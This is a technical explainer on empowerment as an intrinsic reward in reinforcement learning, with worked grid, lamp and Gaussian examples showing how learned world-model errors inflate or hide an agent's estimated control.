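# When empowerment estimates from learned world models stop tracking real control

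## What empowerment is and where an estimate can go wrong

Empowerment measures how much an agent can determine what happens next. An agent is anything that observes its situation and chooses actions, such as a robot, a character in a simulated world or an animal. Empowerment roughly counts the outcomes the agent could reliably bring about, and ignores variation that occurs whatever the agent does. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, use it as a reward that needs no task and leads the agent to go where it has the most options. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained agents this way in Crafter, a survival game in the style of Minecraft. The agents learned to build houses at night, when enemies appear.

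Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in their 2005 paper *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, while looking for a drive general enough to serve many kinds of organism. They modelled it on mobility in the board game Othello, the number of moves open to a player, which good players try to keep high. Counting actions is not quite enough, because a hundred actions with the same result give no control, and one action can have several results. They therefore defined empowerment using a quantity from information theory, the capacity of a communication channel, where the agent's action is the message and its own sensor some steps later is the receiver. Control counts only if its effects reach that sensor. Their companion paper of the same year, *Empowerment*, gives the example of a patient who can make a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon may notice this control, but a patient who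 never perceives the effect will never know of it.

### Mutual information, capacity and a grid

The entropy of a random outcome S′ measures its uncertainty and is defined as H(S′) = −Σ p(s′) ln p(s′). It is zero when the outcome is certain and ln k when there are k equally likely outcomes. Because the logarithm is natural, the unit is the nat. A fair coin toss has an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats, or one bit.

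Now suppose the agent picks an action A at random and an onlooker learns which one. The onlooker's uncertainty about the outcome falls, on average, from H(S′) to H(S′|A). The size of that fall is the mutual information between action and outcome:

$$I(A;S') = H(S') - H(S'|A) = \sum_{a,s'} p(a)\,p(s'|a)\,\ln\frac{p(s'|a)}{p(s')}$$

Both terms matter. If the agent can toss a coin with either hand, the outcome is uncertain, but knowing which hand it used does not help predict the outcome, so the information is zero. If the agent sets a light switch up or down with equal probability, the action determines the outcome, and the information is ln 2. The information is also symmetric, so it equals the amount an onlooker could learn about the action from the outcome. One family of estimators depends on this symmetry.

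The table p(s′|s,a), which gives the probability of each outcome after each action in state s, is the channel. The world fixes it. Mutual information depends on something else as well, namely how often the agent picks each action, and this second ingredient is the source distribution, ω(a|s). Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that any source distribution can achieve. Empowerment is that capacity for the agent's own channel:

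$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{\omega(a|s)} I(A;S'\,|\,s)$$

A may be a single action or a sequence of n actions, in which case n is the horizon and S′ is the state after the last step. The maximisation is hypothetical, because the agent uses it only to work out how it could affect the world. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) point out in their survey of the field, *Empowerment*, that the distribution that achieves the maximum differs from the one an empowerment-seeking agent acts on.

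For example, an agent on a grid can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. A move into a wall leaves the agent in place, and every other move succeeds. With no noise, H(S′|A) is zero, so empowerment is the largest possible H(S′), which is the logarithm of the number of distinct cells the agent can reach. On open ground, the five actions lead to five different cells, and one-step empowerment is ln 5 = 1.609 nats. In a corner, two of the moves run into walls and have the same result as staying. The agent still has five actions but can reach only three cells, so its empowerment is ln 3 = 1.099 nats, about half a nat lower than on open ground.

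Longer horizons work the same way. On an unbounded grid an agent can reach 2n² + 2n + 1 cells in n steps, as Klyubin and colleagues showed in 2005, so over five steps it can reach 61 cells and its empowerment is ln 61 = 4.11 nats. There are 3,125 sequences of five actions, but almost every one ends in a cell that another sequence also reaches.

Empowerment uses capacity instead of the simpler mutual information under uniformly random actions because several actions can lead to the same state. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (Jung, Polani and Stone, 2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last to another. If the agent picks uniformly, it nearly always ends up in the first state, so the mutual information is only 0.056 nats (the paper gives about 0.05). But the agent can choose either state. Capacity reflects this choice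 because it is the maximum mutual information over all action distributions. The maximum here is ln 2, or about 0.693 nats, reached by putting half the probability on the action that leads to the second state and spreading the other half over the remaining 99.

The problem grows with the horizon. Jung and colleagues describe a small world with three states, one of which is a trap that no action escapes. From one of the other states, the two available actions have distinct outcomes, but most longer sequences end in the trap. As the horizon goes from one step to five, the information under uniform actions drops from ln 2 to about 0.13 nats, while the capacity stays at ln 2.

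### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When outcomes are noisy, counting states no longer works. The standard way to find the capacity is an iterative procedure that Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut published independently in 1972. It takes the channel table for one starting state and proceeds as follows.

1. Give every action (or action sequence) the same probability.
2. Average the outcome distributions under the current source to get p(s′).
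3. Score each action by how far its own outcomes stand out from that average: d(a) = Σ p(s′|a) ln [p(s′|a)/p(s′)].
4. Multiply each action's probability by e raised to its score, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.
5. Recompute the scores and average them under the new source. This is the current estimate of the capacity. Stop if it has barely changed since the last pass, and otherwise go back to step 4.

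In the corner of the grid, for example, the algorithm starts by giving each of the five actions probability 0.2. The agent then stays put with probability 0.6 and enters each of the two free neighbouring cells with probability 0.2. The two successful moves score ln(1/0.2) = 1.609, and the three actions that leave the agent in place score ln(1/0.6) = 0.511. The average score, 0.950, is the information under uniform actions. Step 4 changes the weights to 1 for each successful move and 1/3 for each of the other actions. After rescaling, the two moves have probability 1/3 each and the other three actions have probability 1/9 each. All five scores are now ln 3, so the algorithm finishes after one update.

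The algorithm behaves this way in every deterministic world. *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) shows that the optimal source in such a world weights each sequence by one over the number of sequences that end in the same state. With noise the algorithm needs more passes, but it still converges on the capacity. At every pass the capacity lies between the average score and the highest score (0.950 and 1.609 at the start of the corner example), so the user can tell how far off the estimate could still be. Salge and colleagues caution that an action that starts with probability zero stays at zero, because step 4 only multiplies the current probability.

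The problem is therefore solved for a small known world, but the computation grows quickly with the horizon and the number of states. The number of sequences is the number of actions raised to the power of the horizon, so five actions give 3,125 sequences over five steps and 9,765,625 over ten. According to Mohamed and Rezende, the computation scales with the number of sequences times the square of the number of states. For a 20 by 20 grid and a horizon of five, that is on the order of half a billion operations for a single starting cell, which a computer can manage. If the state is instead a 20 by 20 black-and-white image, there are 2^400 possible states, about 10^120, and the table is too large to write down.

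When states are continuous, the sum in step 3 becomes an integral. Jung and colleagues approximate it by drawing random samples from the outcome distribution of each sequence, but the formula also needs each sample's probability under every other sequence, so the computation grows with the square of the number of sequences. Salge and colleagues describe a variant that needs less computation because it keeps only the few sequences that contribute most to empowerment and builds longer ones from their endpoints. An agent with perfect knowledge of its world can therefore still misestimate its own empowerment. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation*, a 2019 workshop paper, notes that the calculation remains a significant challenge even when the dynamics are known and the agent observes the full state.

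### Three routes to an estimate

Most agents do not know their environment perfectly, so they must estimate empowerment from a record of what they did and what followed. Methods differ in what they learn from that record.

With a forward model, the agent fits an approximation of the channel and computes the capacity of that approximation. In small discrete worlds, it can do this by trying random actions and counting the results, one of the options that *Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) describes. Jung and colleagues used Gaussian processes, a regression method that returns a mean and a variance for each prediction. They trained one process for each action and each coordinate of the state, and chained the one-step predictions to look several steps ahead. Blahut-Arimoto then runs on the learned table as it would on the real one. Its running check still works, but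 it confirms only the capacity of the learned table.

A decoder works backwards. It is a learned model q(a|s,s′) that guesses which action the agent took from the states before and after. Its usefulness comes from an inequality that holds for any decoder, good or bad:

$$I(A;S'\,|\,s) \;\geq\; H(A\,|\,s) + \mathbb{E}\big[\ln q(a\,|\,s,s')\big]$$

The expectation is over actions drawn from the source and outcomes drawn from the channel. If the decoder always assigns probability 1 to the action taken, the last term is zero and the bound equals the entropy of the actions. If there are N equally likely actions and the decoder gives each of them probability 1/N, the last term is −ln N and the bound is zero. The inequality holds because no decoder q can have a better average log score than the true probabilities of the actions given the outcome, and it becomes an equality when q equals those probabilities.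 Maximising the right-hand side over both the decoder and the source gives a lower bound on empowerment.

Mohamed and Rezende, who brought this approach to deep learning, valued it because the channel enters only through an average, which the agent can estimate by acting and recording what happens. This requires no forward model, which they considered hard to learn accurately. They checked the method against Blahut-Arimoto in rooms with at most 400 states. In a two-room world, the estimates correlated with the exact values at 1.00, with an R² of 0.90, so the cells were in the right order but the values were somewhat off.

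Real outcomes are hard to collect, however, because the agent must try many different actions from the same state, and outside a simulator it can rarely return to that state. A hybrid approach has the agent learn a forward model, use it to generate imagined outcomes for many actions, and fit the decoder to those. *Latent-Predictive Empowerment* (2024) measures empowerment using only models that predict in a learned, compressed representation. It learned sets of skills as large as those of the leading method that requires a simulator. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (Garg, Myers and colleagues, 2026) uses only a fixed set of logged transitions, with no new interaction. Its method has no separate decoder, but the outcomes in its calculation also come from a learned model, which predicts the states each skill would visit.

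### What the agent could do and what its skills do

Defining empowerment over skills instead of action sequences can change its value even when the estimate is exact. In the original definition, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions in advance and carries it out without reacting to what it observes, which information theorists call open-loop. A skill is a policy that takes a code z as an extra input and can react to observations along the way. The channel then runs from the code to a later state. Recent work usually samples that state at a random time, with nearer times more likely, instead of after exactly n steps.

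An agent's empowerment can depend on whether it can react to what it observes. Suppose a coin toss sets a switch up or down, and the agent may then flip the switch or leave it alone. An agent that decides in advance has no influence on the final position, which is up half the time either way, so its open-loop empowerment is zero. An agent that looks first can have one skill that always ends with the switch up and another that always ends with it down, so its empowerment over skills is ln 2. Feedback makes no difference in a world without noise, and Salge and colleagues guessed in 2013 that it would make little difference in most scenarios. In noisy worlds, however, the two definitions can give very different numbers for the same agent, so a comparison between methods has to use the same definition throughout.

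Skills also make it easier to confuse two kinds of empowerment, which *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) calls potential and effective. Potential empowerment is a property of the state, a maximum over everything the agent could do there. Effective empowerment is the mutual information that one particular set of skills achieves, with no maximisation. In the paper's example, a hiker on a mountain peak has potential empowerment because there are several trails to choose from, and has effective empowerment by actually going down different trails on different days. A set of skills can never exercise more control than the state makes available, so effective empowerment is a lower bound on potential empowerment.

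The bound can be loose. Suppose an agent in the middle of the open grid has three skills: go north, go east and stay. They lead to three different cells, so the estimate is ln 3 = 1.099 nats, but the state's empowerment is 1.609 nats. In the south-west corner, where the only free moves are north and east, the same skills also give ln 3, which is the state's full empowerment. An agent that relied on this estimate could not distinguish the middle of the grid from that corner. Garg and colleagues criticize earlier estimators for this problem, many of which measure the control of the agent's current policy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls that quantity on-policy empowerment.

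Many skill-learning methods also fix the distribution over codes and train only the policy, as *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) observes. Empowerment is a maximum over source distributions, but Ji, Levine and colleagues prove that a uniform distribution can still reach that maximum if the policy is flexible enough to reassign codes to behaviours. The grid agent loses control because it has three codes and needs five, not because the distribution is fixed.

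### Splitting the error in two

Three quantities are now in play. True empowerment, E, is the capacity of the real channel. Model empowerment, E_m, is the exact capacity of the agent's learned model. Estimated empowerment, Ê, is the number the algorithm returns. Salge and colleagues already separated the first from the agent's own approximation, which they warned could be skewed by the quality of its world model. Adding and subtracting E_m splits the total error:

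$$\hat{\mathcal{E}} - \mathcal{E} \;=\; \underbrace{(\hat{\mathcal{E}} - \mathcal{E}_m)}_{\text{estimator error}} \;+\; \underbrace{(\mathcal{E}_m - \mathcal{E})}_{\text{model error}}$$

This identity holds as long as all three terms refer to the same actions, horizon and outcome variables. The routes differ in which of the two errors they introduce. Blahut-Arimoto, run to convergence on a learned table, has almost no estimator error, so nearly all of its error comes from the model. A decoder that the agent fits and evaluates on real outcomes has only estimator error, because it uses the real channel. A decoder fitted and evaluated on imagined outcomes has both errors.

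A lower-bound estimator has an error of zero or less, apart from sampling noise. Model error can have either sign, because a learned model can add false differences between outcomes or blur real ones. A valid lower bound on model empowerment can therefore exceed true empowerment if model error is positive and larger than the gap between the bound and model empowerment.

Suppose an agent has two buttons and two lamps. In reality, one lamp lights at random whichever button the agent presses, so true empowerment is zero. In the learned model, the left button lights the left lamp and the right button lights the right lamp, so model empowerment is ln 2 = 0.693 nats. Suppose we train a decoder on imagined outcomes and stop when it gives the correct button a probability of 0.9. If the two buttons are equally likely, the lower bound on model empowerment is ln 2 + ln 0.9 = 0.588 nats. The estimator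 error is −0.105 and the model error is +0.693, so the estimate overstates the agent's control by 0.588 nats. With more training, the decoder approaches certainty and the estimate rises toward 0.693, which is closer to model empowerment but further from the true value.

The same decoder can instead be scored on real outcomes. The lamp that lights matches the button half the time. The decoder gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 when they match and 0.1 when they don't, so the bound is now ln 2 + ½ ln 0.9 + ½ ln 0.1 = −0.511 nats. This is a valid lower bound on the true value of zero, though a useless one. The inequality holds for any decoder, even one trained on imagined outcomes, as long as the outcomes in the average come from the real channel.

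The two errors can also cancel. This happens when the agent with three skills is in a corner and its model omits the walls. Empowerment under the model is ln 5, but true empowerment is ln 3, so the model error is +0.511. The three skills reach three imagined cells, which gives an estimate of ln 3 and an estimator error of −0.511. The estimate, 1.099, therefore matches the true value. In the middle of the grid the estimate is also 1.099, but the true value is 1.609.

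## How errors in the learned model create or hide control

Suppose the agent can compute capacity exactly, so any error comes from its model. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, call true empowerment "objective" and model empowerment "subjective". Subjective empowerment approaches objective empowerment as the agent's beliefs become more accurate. Until then, most kinds of model error bias the estimate in a particular direction.

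An error in the learned model creates apparent control if it makes the predicted outcomes of different actions easier to tell apart, and hides real control if it makes them harder to tell apart. Some serious prediction errors do neither. *WorldRoamBench* (2026), a benchmark for video models that a user steers from the keyboard, describes one in Google's Genie 3. When the user presses the key for moving right, the model turns the camera to the right instead. The key still has a distinct effect, so the estimated empowerment is unchanged unless another key already turns the camera.

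### Counting outcomes from limited data

The simplest learned model is a table of counts. If an outcome followed an action in 5 trials out of 20, the table gives it a probability of 0.25. This estimate is unbiased, meaning that it averages out to the true probability over many repetitions of the experiment. But the capacity computed from the table is, on average, higher than the true capacity.

The reason is that mutual information, for a fixed source distribution, is a convex function of the channel. A mixture of two channels never carries more information than the two carry on average, and it usually carries less. Take the two buttons and two lamps again. In one possible channel, each button lights the lamp on its own side, and in another, each button lights the opposite lamp. Either channel carries ln 2 nats. A half-and-half mixture lights a random lamp whichever button the agent presses,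 and carries nothing. Capacity is convex too, because it is the maximum of many convex functions, one for each source distribution. Jensen's inequality says that the average value of a convex function is at least its value at the average. If p is the real channel, p̂ the agent's table and C the capacity, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(\hat p)\big] \;\geq\; C\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat p]\big) = C(p)$$

Suppose the lamps light at random, and the agent presses each button once. Half the time both presses light the same lamp, and the table has a capacity of zero. The other half they light different lamps, and the table has a capacity of ln 2. The average is 0.347 nats, although the agent has no control. With two presses of each button, the average falls to 0.198 nats. These averages are above zero because chance differences between the buttons can raise the capacity, and capacity cannot be negative, so no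 underestimates offset the overestimates.

The overstatement grows with the number of actions. An agent with five actions and a horizon of three steps, as in the pendulum and bicycle tasks of Jung and colleagues, has 125 possible action sequences. Suppose there are ten equally likely outcomes and no sequence affects which one occurs. After a single trial of each sequence, every row of the table contains one 1 and nine 0s. The fitted model looks deterministic and almost certainly includes all ten outcomes, so Blahut-Arimoto gives an empowerment of ln 10 = 2.303 nats when the true value is 0.

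Neuroscientists meet the same problem when they ask how much a neuron's response reveals about a stimulus. Ince, Schultz and Panzeri (2015), in *Estimating Information-Theoretic Quantities*, simulated a neuron that responded identically to two stimuli. With 40 trials per stimulus, the two histograms still differed by chance, so the neuron appeared to carry information. They give an approximation for the size of this bias. When every outcome can follow every action, it is, in nats,

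$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(|A|-1)(|S'|-1)}{2N}$$

where |A| is the number of actions or sequences, |S′| the number of outcomes and N the total number of trials. The approximation holds only if each outcome has occurred many times after each action. For the 125 sequences with one trial each it gives 4.46 nats, more than ten outcomes could ever carry. With 100 trials per sequence, or 12,500 in all, it gives a more believable 0.045.

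In one simulation with 256 possible responses, Ince and colleagues found that the bias became negligible at about 32 trials per response for each stimulus. By that rule, the grid agent with a horizon of five would need about six million trials from a single starting cell if noise could carry it to any of the 61 cells. *Minimax rates of entropy estimation on large alphabets via best polynomial approximation* (2014) proves that an entropy estimate computed from counts is inconsistent when there are fewer samples than outcomes, so its error need not shrink to zero. An agent that counted images would always have fewer samples than outcomes.

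The formula also assumes a fixed source, whereas capacity is found by maximising over sources. This maximisation shifts probability toward the sequences whose records look most distinctive, including those that look distinctive by chance, so the formula gives something closer to a minimum than to a typical value.

*Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) derives the same upward bias for information conditional on a third variable. It presents the bias as an advantage because, in that setting, overstating a dependence is safer than missing one. When an agent measures its own control, however, overstating that control is riskier than missing it.

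*First-principles prediction of the information processing capacity of a simple genetic circuit* (2020) gives a laboratory example, using Blahut-Arimoto to estimate capacity from fluorescence readings. An experimental control that should have had zero capacity was expected to show some if the readings were sorted into too many bins, because finer bins leave fewer readings in each. To correct this bias, the paper recomputed the capacity on smaller and smaller subsets of the data, plotted it against 1/N, where N is the subset size, and extended the line to 1/N = 0. This works only when there is enough data for the bias to shrink in proportion to 1/N, so it doesn't help with one trial per sequence.

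### How noise becomes control

Uncontrollable noise gives an agent no true empowerment. A screen of random static, for example, is equally unpredictable whatever the agent does. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* proves, under its assumptions, that representations learned through empowerment retain only the parts of the world that the agent can control.

That protection depends on the learned channel being correct. A large neural network trained on few transitions can memorise them, with much the same result as a table of counts. If the only recorded trial of a left turn was followed by a particular pattern of static, the model predicts that pattern after every left turn. More varied noise makes the overestimate worse. Ten possible outcomes would limit the estimate for the 125 action sequences to ln 10 = 2.30 nats, but with millions of possible static patterns, each sequence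 gets its own pattern and the estimate reaches ln 125 = 4.83 nats.

One way to prevent this is to remove the false link from the model. In *Towards Empowerment Gain through Causal Structure Learning in Model-Based RL*, Cao, Feng and colleagues (2025) first train a dense model, in which every action can affect every state variable, and then learn a binary mask that removes links that appear not to exist. If the mask cuts every path from the action to the static, the static can no longer add to the empowerment estimate. But a mask that deletes a real link hides real control. Cao and colleagues partly guard against this with a curiosity reward for transitions that the dense model predicts better than the masked one. Across six environments, their method recovered causal structure more accurately than competing methods and learned tasks with less data. These results support the remedy only indirectly,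 because neither measures the error in the empowerment estimate.

### The wrong noise level or the wrong effect size

Many models predict a continuous state by giving a mean and a variance. In the simplest case the state is a position, the agent's action adds a push to it, and the world adds Gaussian noise with variance σ². If the average squared push cannot exceed P, the capacity is

$$\mathcal{E} = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{P}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

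This is the difference between the outcome's entropy before and after an observer learns the push. The outcome's variance is P + σ² before and σ² after, and the entropy of a Gaussian is a constant plus half the logarithm of its variance.

When P and σ² are both 1, the agent has 0.347 nats of empowerment. If the learned model has the correct effect of the push but a noise variance of 0.01, the estimate is 2.308 nats. This error can easily arise when the noise is estimated from how closely the model fits its own training data. In ordinary linear regression with k coefficients and n data points, the expected average squared residual is 1 − k/n times the true noise variance. With 50 coefficients and 100 transitions, that is half the true variance, which would give an estimate of 0.549 nats. With 99 coefficients, it is a hundredth of the true variance, which would give the 2.308 nats above.

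Overestimating the noise does less damage here. If the model sets the noise variance to 100, the estimate falls to 0.005 nats, which is 0.342 too low. The overconfident model, which set the variance to 0.01, gave an estimate 1.961 too high. Empowerment cannot go below zero, so when an agent has little control, a pessimistic model can lower the estimate only slightly, while an optimistic one can raise it a lot. The two errors are closer in size for an agent with strong control. If the true ratio of P to σ² is 100, dividing the noise variance by 100 adds 2.298 nats to the estimate and multiplying it by 100 removes 1.961.

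Misjudging the size of an action's effect distorts the estimate in the same way as misjudging the noise, because only the ratio of signal power to noise variance matters. If the model predicts that every push moves the object twice as far as it really does, the signal power is four times too high, and the empowerment estimate is 0.805 nats instead of 0.347. Dividing the noise variance by four would give the same estimate.

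If the model misjudged the noise by the same factor everywhere, the ranking of states in this example would stay the same, which is enough for an agent that only needs to find where it has the most control. But learned models seldom err so evenly. A network may be overconfident where it has memorised a few transitions and accurate where it was trained on thousands, which can rank the wrong state highest.

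A related error arises in methods that learn the average outcome separately. Kobayashi (2026), in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*, trains one model to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict it from the current state alone. The empowerment is the average divergence between the two predictions. If the second model does not match the true average of the first, the result is no longer the mutual information of any channel:

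$$\mathbb{E}_a\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p(s'|s,a)\,\|\,m(s'|s))\big] = I_{\text{model}}(A;S'|s) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\hat p(s'|s)\,\|\,m(s'|s))$$

Here m is the separate model of the average, and D_KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. It is never negative, so a mismatch can only add to the estimate. Suppose the first model has correctly learned that each lamp lights half the time whichever button the agent presses, but the second, trained on older data, gives the left lamp a probability of 0.8. The agent's estimated control is then 0.223 nats, even though its choice of button has no effect on the lamps. Kobayashi also notes that modelling errors may lead the agent to prefer states where its intervention increases uncertainty.

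### Missing walls

A model that omits walls, locked doors or joint limits predicts different outcomes for actions that really have the same outcome. On the grid, a smooth model that always predicts a move of one cell in the chosen direction is right almost everywhere, but it gives the corner the same empowerment as the centre, which is 0.511 nats too high.

The error grows with the horizon. In five steps from a corner the agent can reach 21 cells, but a model without walls predicts 61, so the empowerment estimate is 4.111 nats instead of 3.045. The error is 1.066 nats, up from 0.511 at one step, and it approaches ln 4 = 1.386 as the horizon lengthens. In a long corridor one cell wide, where the agent can reach only 11 cells in five steps, the five-step error is 1.713 nats. On a grid without noise, only obstacles make one cell more empowered than another, so a model without them gives the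 same value everywhere, even though its average prediction error can be tiny.

Current video world models, which generate what an agent would see after each command, often make this mistake. In *Non-penetrating World Models*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 100 routes that command the camera straight into a solid obstacle. On average, 74% of the resulting videos went through the obstacle or erased it. The rate was between 77% and 95% for five of the models, but only 11% for the sixth, WorldPlay2, mostly because its camera backed away instead. Describing the obstacle in a text prompt, with its distance and an instruction to stop or slide, barely helped the other five.

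These failure rates are for videos, but the grid gives a sense of how large the resulting errors in empowerment could be. If a model let the agent through each wall of the corner 74% of the time and stopped it otherwise, the corner's estimated empowerment would be 1.367 nats, about halfway between the true value and the value with no walls. If the model always let the agent through, the error would be the full 0.511 nats. A model that makes the agent back away from a wall can predict the wrong outcome and still give the right empowerment. An agent facing a single wall has four distinct outcomes from its five actions, and there are still four if the model turns the blocked move into a step backwards.

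The likely cause is the training data. People who record videos and games mostly steer around obstacles, so blocked commands are rare in the data, and they have tended to be rare in benchmarks too. Dai and colleagues count only 13 of 158 cases in an earlier navigation benchmark that drive into a visible obstacle. This rarity may be why published scores can look so much better. The *Qwen-RobotWorld Technical Report* (2026) lists penetration scores between 0.73 and 1.00 (the best possible) for seven general video models, on a benchmark that is not designed to drive the model into walls. The models also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

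Harder physical tests give results more like those of Dai and colleagues. In *MiraBench* (2026), which tests world models for robots, the strongest of four models produced visibly interpenetrating objects in one rollout out of 15, and the other three did so in more than half. *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models* (2026) finds that in collision scenes, models still pass objects through obstacles even when their videos score highly on appearance, so an agent cannot tell from how realistic a video looks whether the model treats walls as solid.

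The network's hidden states often contain the missing information. Dai and colleagues trained a small prediction head, with under two million parameters, to predict from each frozen model's hidden states whether a command would cause a collision. Replacing the unsafe commands cut the average violation rate from 74% to 16%. This repair can also hide control, because it sometimes changes safe commands. In tests on true video histories, the better of its two modes changed between 4% and 15% of safe commands for five of the models and 31% for the sixth. If two safe commands become the same motion, the model has lost a real option. A cruder guard that halts the camera at obstacles can also hide control, because in reality an agent that walks into a wall at an angle slides along it.

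Models can also add obstacles that do not exist. Happy Oyster, another system in *WorldRoamBench*, generated a new obstacle in a character's path and enforced the collision so strictly that no movement key could free the character. In that model the character's empowerment over its own position is zero, though nothing in the original scene blocked it. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) describes a model that receives an image of an unfamiliar maze and reconstructs it with the agent and the goal in the right places but with the walls of a maze from its training data. This error is present before the model predicts its first step. The model overstates empowerment where it has removed a wall and understates it where it has added one.

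### Errors that build up over a rollout

To look several steps ahead, an agent usually feeds a one-step model's predictions back into the model. Jung and colleagues passed only the predicted mean to each next step and kept the variance of the final prediction. They acknowledge that this tends to understate the variance because it ignores the uncertainty of every earlier step, but they consider the error negligible for their horizons of three to five steps.

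Whether it is negligible depends on the system. In the pushed-object example, suppose the agent makes five pushes in a row, each with power 1, and every step adds noise of variance 1. The agent does best by making all five pushes the same, so their sum is five times one push and has power 25. The noise is independent from step to step, so its variances add up to 5. True empowerment is ½ ln(1 + 25/5) = 0.896 nats. If the model keeps only the last step's noise, the estimate is ½ ln(1 + 25) = 1.629 nats, almost twice as much. With three steps, the true value is 0.693 nats and the estimate is 1.151.

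The problem remains in a less noisy environment. If the noise at each step has a variance of 0.01, the true value is 3.108 and the reported value is 3.912, a slightly larger gap than before. As the noise shrinks, the gap approaches ½ ln 5 = 0.805. It closes only when a finite set of sequences becomes almost perfectly distinguishable, because both values then reach the same maximum. In that case, Jung and colleagues are right that the lost variance hardly matters.

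Stability matters even more. Suppose the object's displacement halves at every step before the next push, as it might with strong damping. Early noise has mostly died away by the end, so ignoring it raises the five-step estimate only from 0.670 to 0.779. If the displacement instead doubles at every step, early noise has the largest effect on the outcome. The true value is again 0.670, but the model's estimate is 3.434. An upright pendulum and a gymnast in a handstand are both unstable in this way. Jung and colleagues used empowerment to find and hold both positions, using the known dynamics in each case, but they tested a learned model only on the pendulum.

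Errors in the mean also accumulate. On the grid, "north then east" and "east then north" lead to the same cell, but a continuous model with a small error that depends on the order of the moves will predict slightly different endpoints. If the model also predicts almost no noise, even these small differences make the endpoints distinguishable, and the estimate can rise from ln 61 = 4.11 toward ln 3,125 = 8.05, as if every five-step sequence had its own endpoint.

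The accumulated error in large world models is seldom small. Hansen and Wang trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated control tasks and tested it on ten new ones. On a standard measure of image similarity to the real future, its rollouts scored about 12 decibels lower than a frozen copy of the last frame. After further training on 50 episodes of human play per task, they scored about 4 decibels higher than the frozen frame. Some of the errors are physically impossible events, such as a ball in Pong that teleports back into play after a point. *MEND* (2026) found that errors also compound during rollouts in models that predict in a compressed representation instead of pixels, and that a small share of the representation accounts for much of the total error.

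Neither result shows whether model errors make the empowerment estimate too high or too low. The estimate includes control the agent doesn't have if the rollouts for different actions drift in different wrong directions, and it misses control the agent does have if they all drift toward the same familiar scene.

### Predictions that blur or ignore the action

The same convexity that makes a noisy table overestimate control makes a model that averages underestimate it. Suppose each prediction is a mixture, with weight 1 − λ on the correct outcome distribution for that action and weight λ on a fixed distribution that is the same for all actions. The fixed part carries no information about the action, so the mixture's capacity is at most 1 − λ times the true capacity, and often far less. For example, if each of two buttons lights its own lamp and the model mixes this half-and-half with a random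 lamp, it gives each button a 75% chance of lighting the right one. The estimated capacity then falls by about four fifths, from 0.693 nats to 0.131.

At the extreme, the model ignores the action altogether. The video it generates looks plausible but shows roughly the same future whatever the agent does. Hansen and Wang call this action-marginalized hallucination. Model empowerment is then close to zero, however much control the agent really has.

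Expert demonstrations encourage a learned model to ignore actions. Suppose an expert on the open grid goes east 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% equally among the other four actions. The mutual information between action and outcome in these data is only 0.070 nats, although the cell's empowerment is 1.609 nats. On held-out expert data, a model that ignores the action and always predicts the expert's usual mixture of outcomes would have an average log score only 0.070 nats below that of a perfect model, but its empowerment estimate would be zero.

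Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, turn this into a theorem. They measure how much better a model predicts real outcomes when it receives the action than when its predictions are averaged over the actions, and call the difference Î. For any model,

$$\hat I \;\leq\; I(A;S'\,|\,S)$$

where the right-hand side is the true mutual information under the same states and the same action frequencies. The proof is short. The gap between the two sides equals the model's prediction error for individual actions minus its error after averaging over actions, and averaging cannot make that error larger. When an expert barely varies its actions, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the training data give the model almost no reason to respond to the command.

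The theorem limits correctly predicted influence but not spurious influence, so it does not cap model empowerment. For example, a model that gives each button a 90% chance of lighting its own lamp, when the lamps are really random, has a model empowerment of 0.368 nats and an Î of −0.511. The theorem also does not rule out a model that extrapolates correctly to actions the expert never took, though Bateman and colleagues doubt that this will happen reliably without assumptions built into the model.

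Their experiments support this doubt. In a simulated task where a robot pushes a T-shaped block, they trained video models on different datasets and measured how much of the robot's pushing tip each model placed correctly over 33 predicted steps. They tested the models on the behaviour of a weak policy, which makes mistakes the expert would not. The model trained on 3,000 expert episodes scored 0.267, and the one trained on 300,000 scored 0.275. The score rose to 0.485 when they added to the original 3,000 another 500 episodes from a policy rewarded for visiting neglected states and taking actions identifiable from their outcomes. But on a policy that pushes the block away from the goal, the model trained on 300,000 expert episodes was still better at tracking the tip and the block together, scoring 0.198 against 0.165 for the model trained on the mixed data.

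Hansen and Wang measured the same fault by giving the model the wrong actions. They shuffled the actions among the examples in a batch and calculated the ratio of the resulting prediction error to the error under the correct actions. If shuffling raises the error by less than 10%, they count the actions as ignored. Their original model had a ratio of 1.08 on expert episodes from the ten new tasks and 1.12, just above the threshold, on a mixture of expert and human play. Fine-tuning on 50 episodes of human play per task raised the ratio on the mixture to 2.42. Like Bateman and colleagues, Hansen and Wang attribute the failure to gaps in the data, but they tested only one size of model and only simulated tasks.

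A model that responds to the action can still hide control if it cannot represent the shape of the outcome distribution. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* describes how a single Gaussian fitted to several distinct outcomes puts its mean between them, where nothing may ever happen, and widens its variance to cover them all. Suppose one lever sends a ball to −1 or +1 on a line with equal probability. Another leaves it at 0 half the time and otherwise sends it to −1.414 or +1.414 with equal probability. No position is possible under both levers, so the ball's position always identifies the lever, and empowerment is ln 2. But under both levers the position has mean 0 and variance 1, so the fitted Gaussians are identical and model empowerment is zero. More data will not help, because the model already has the correct mean and variance.

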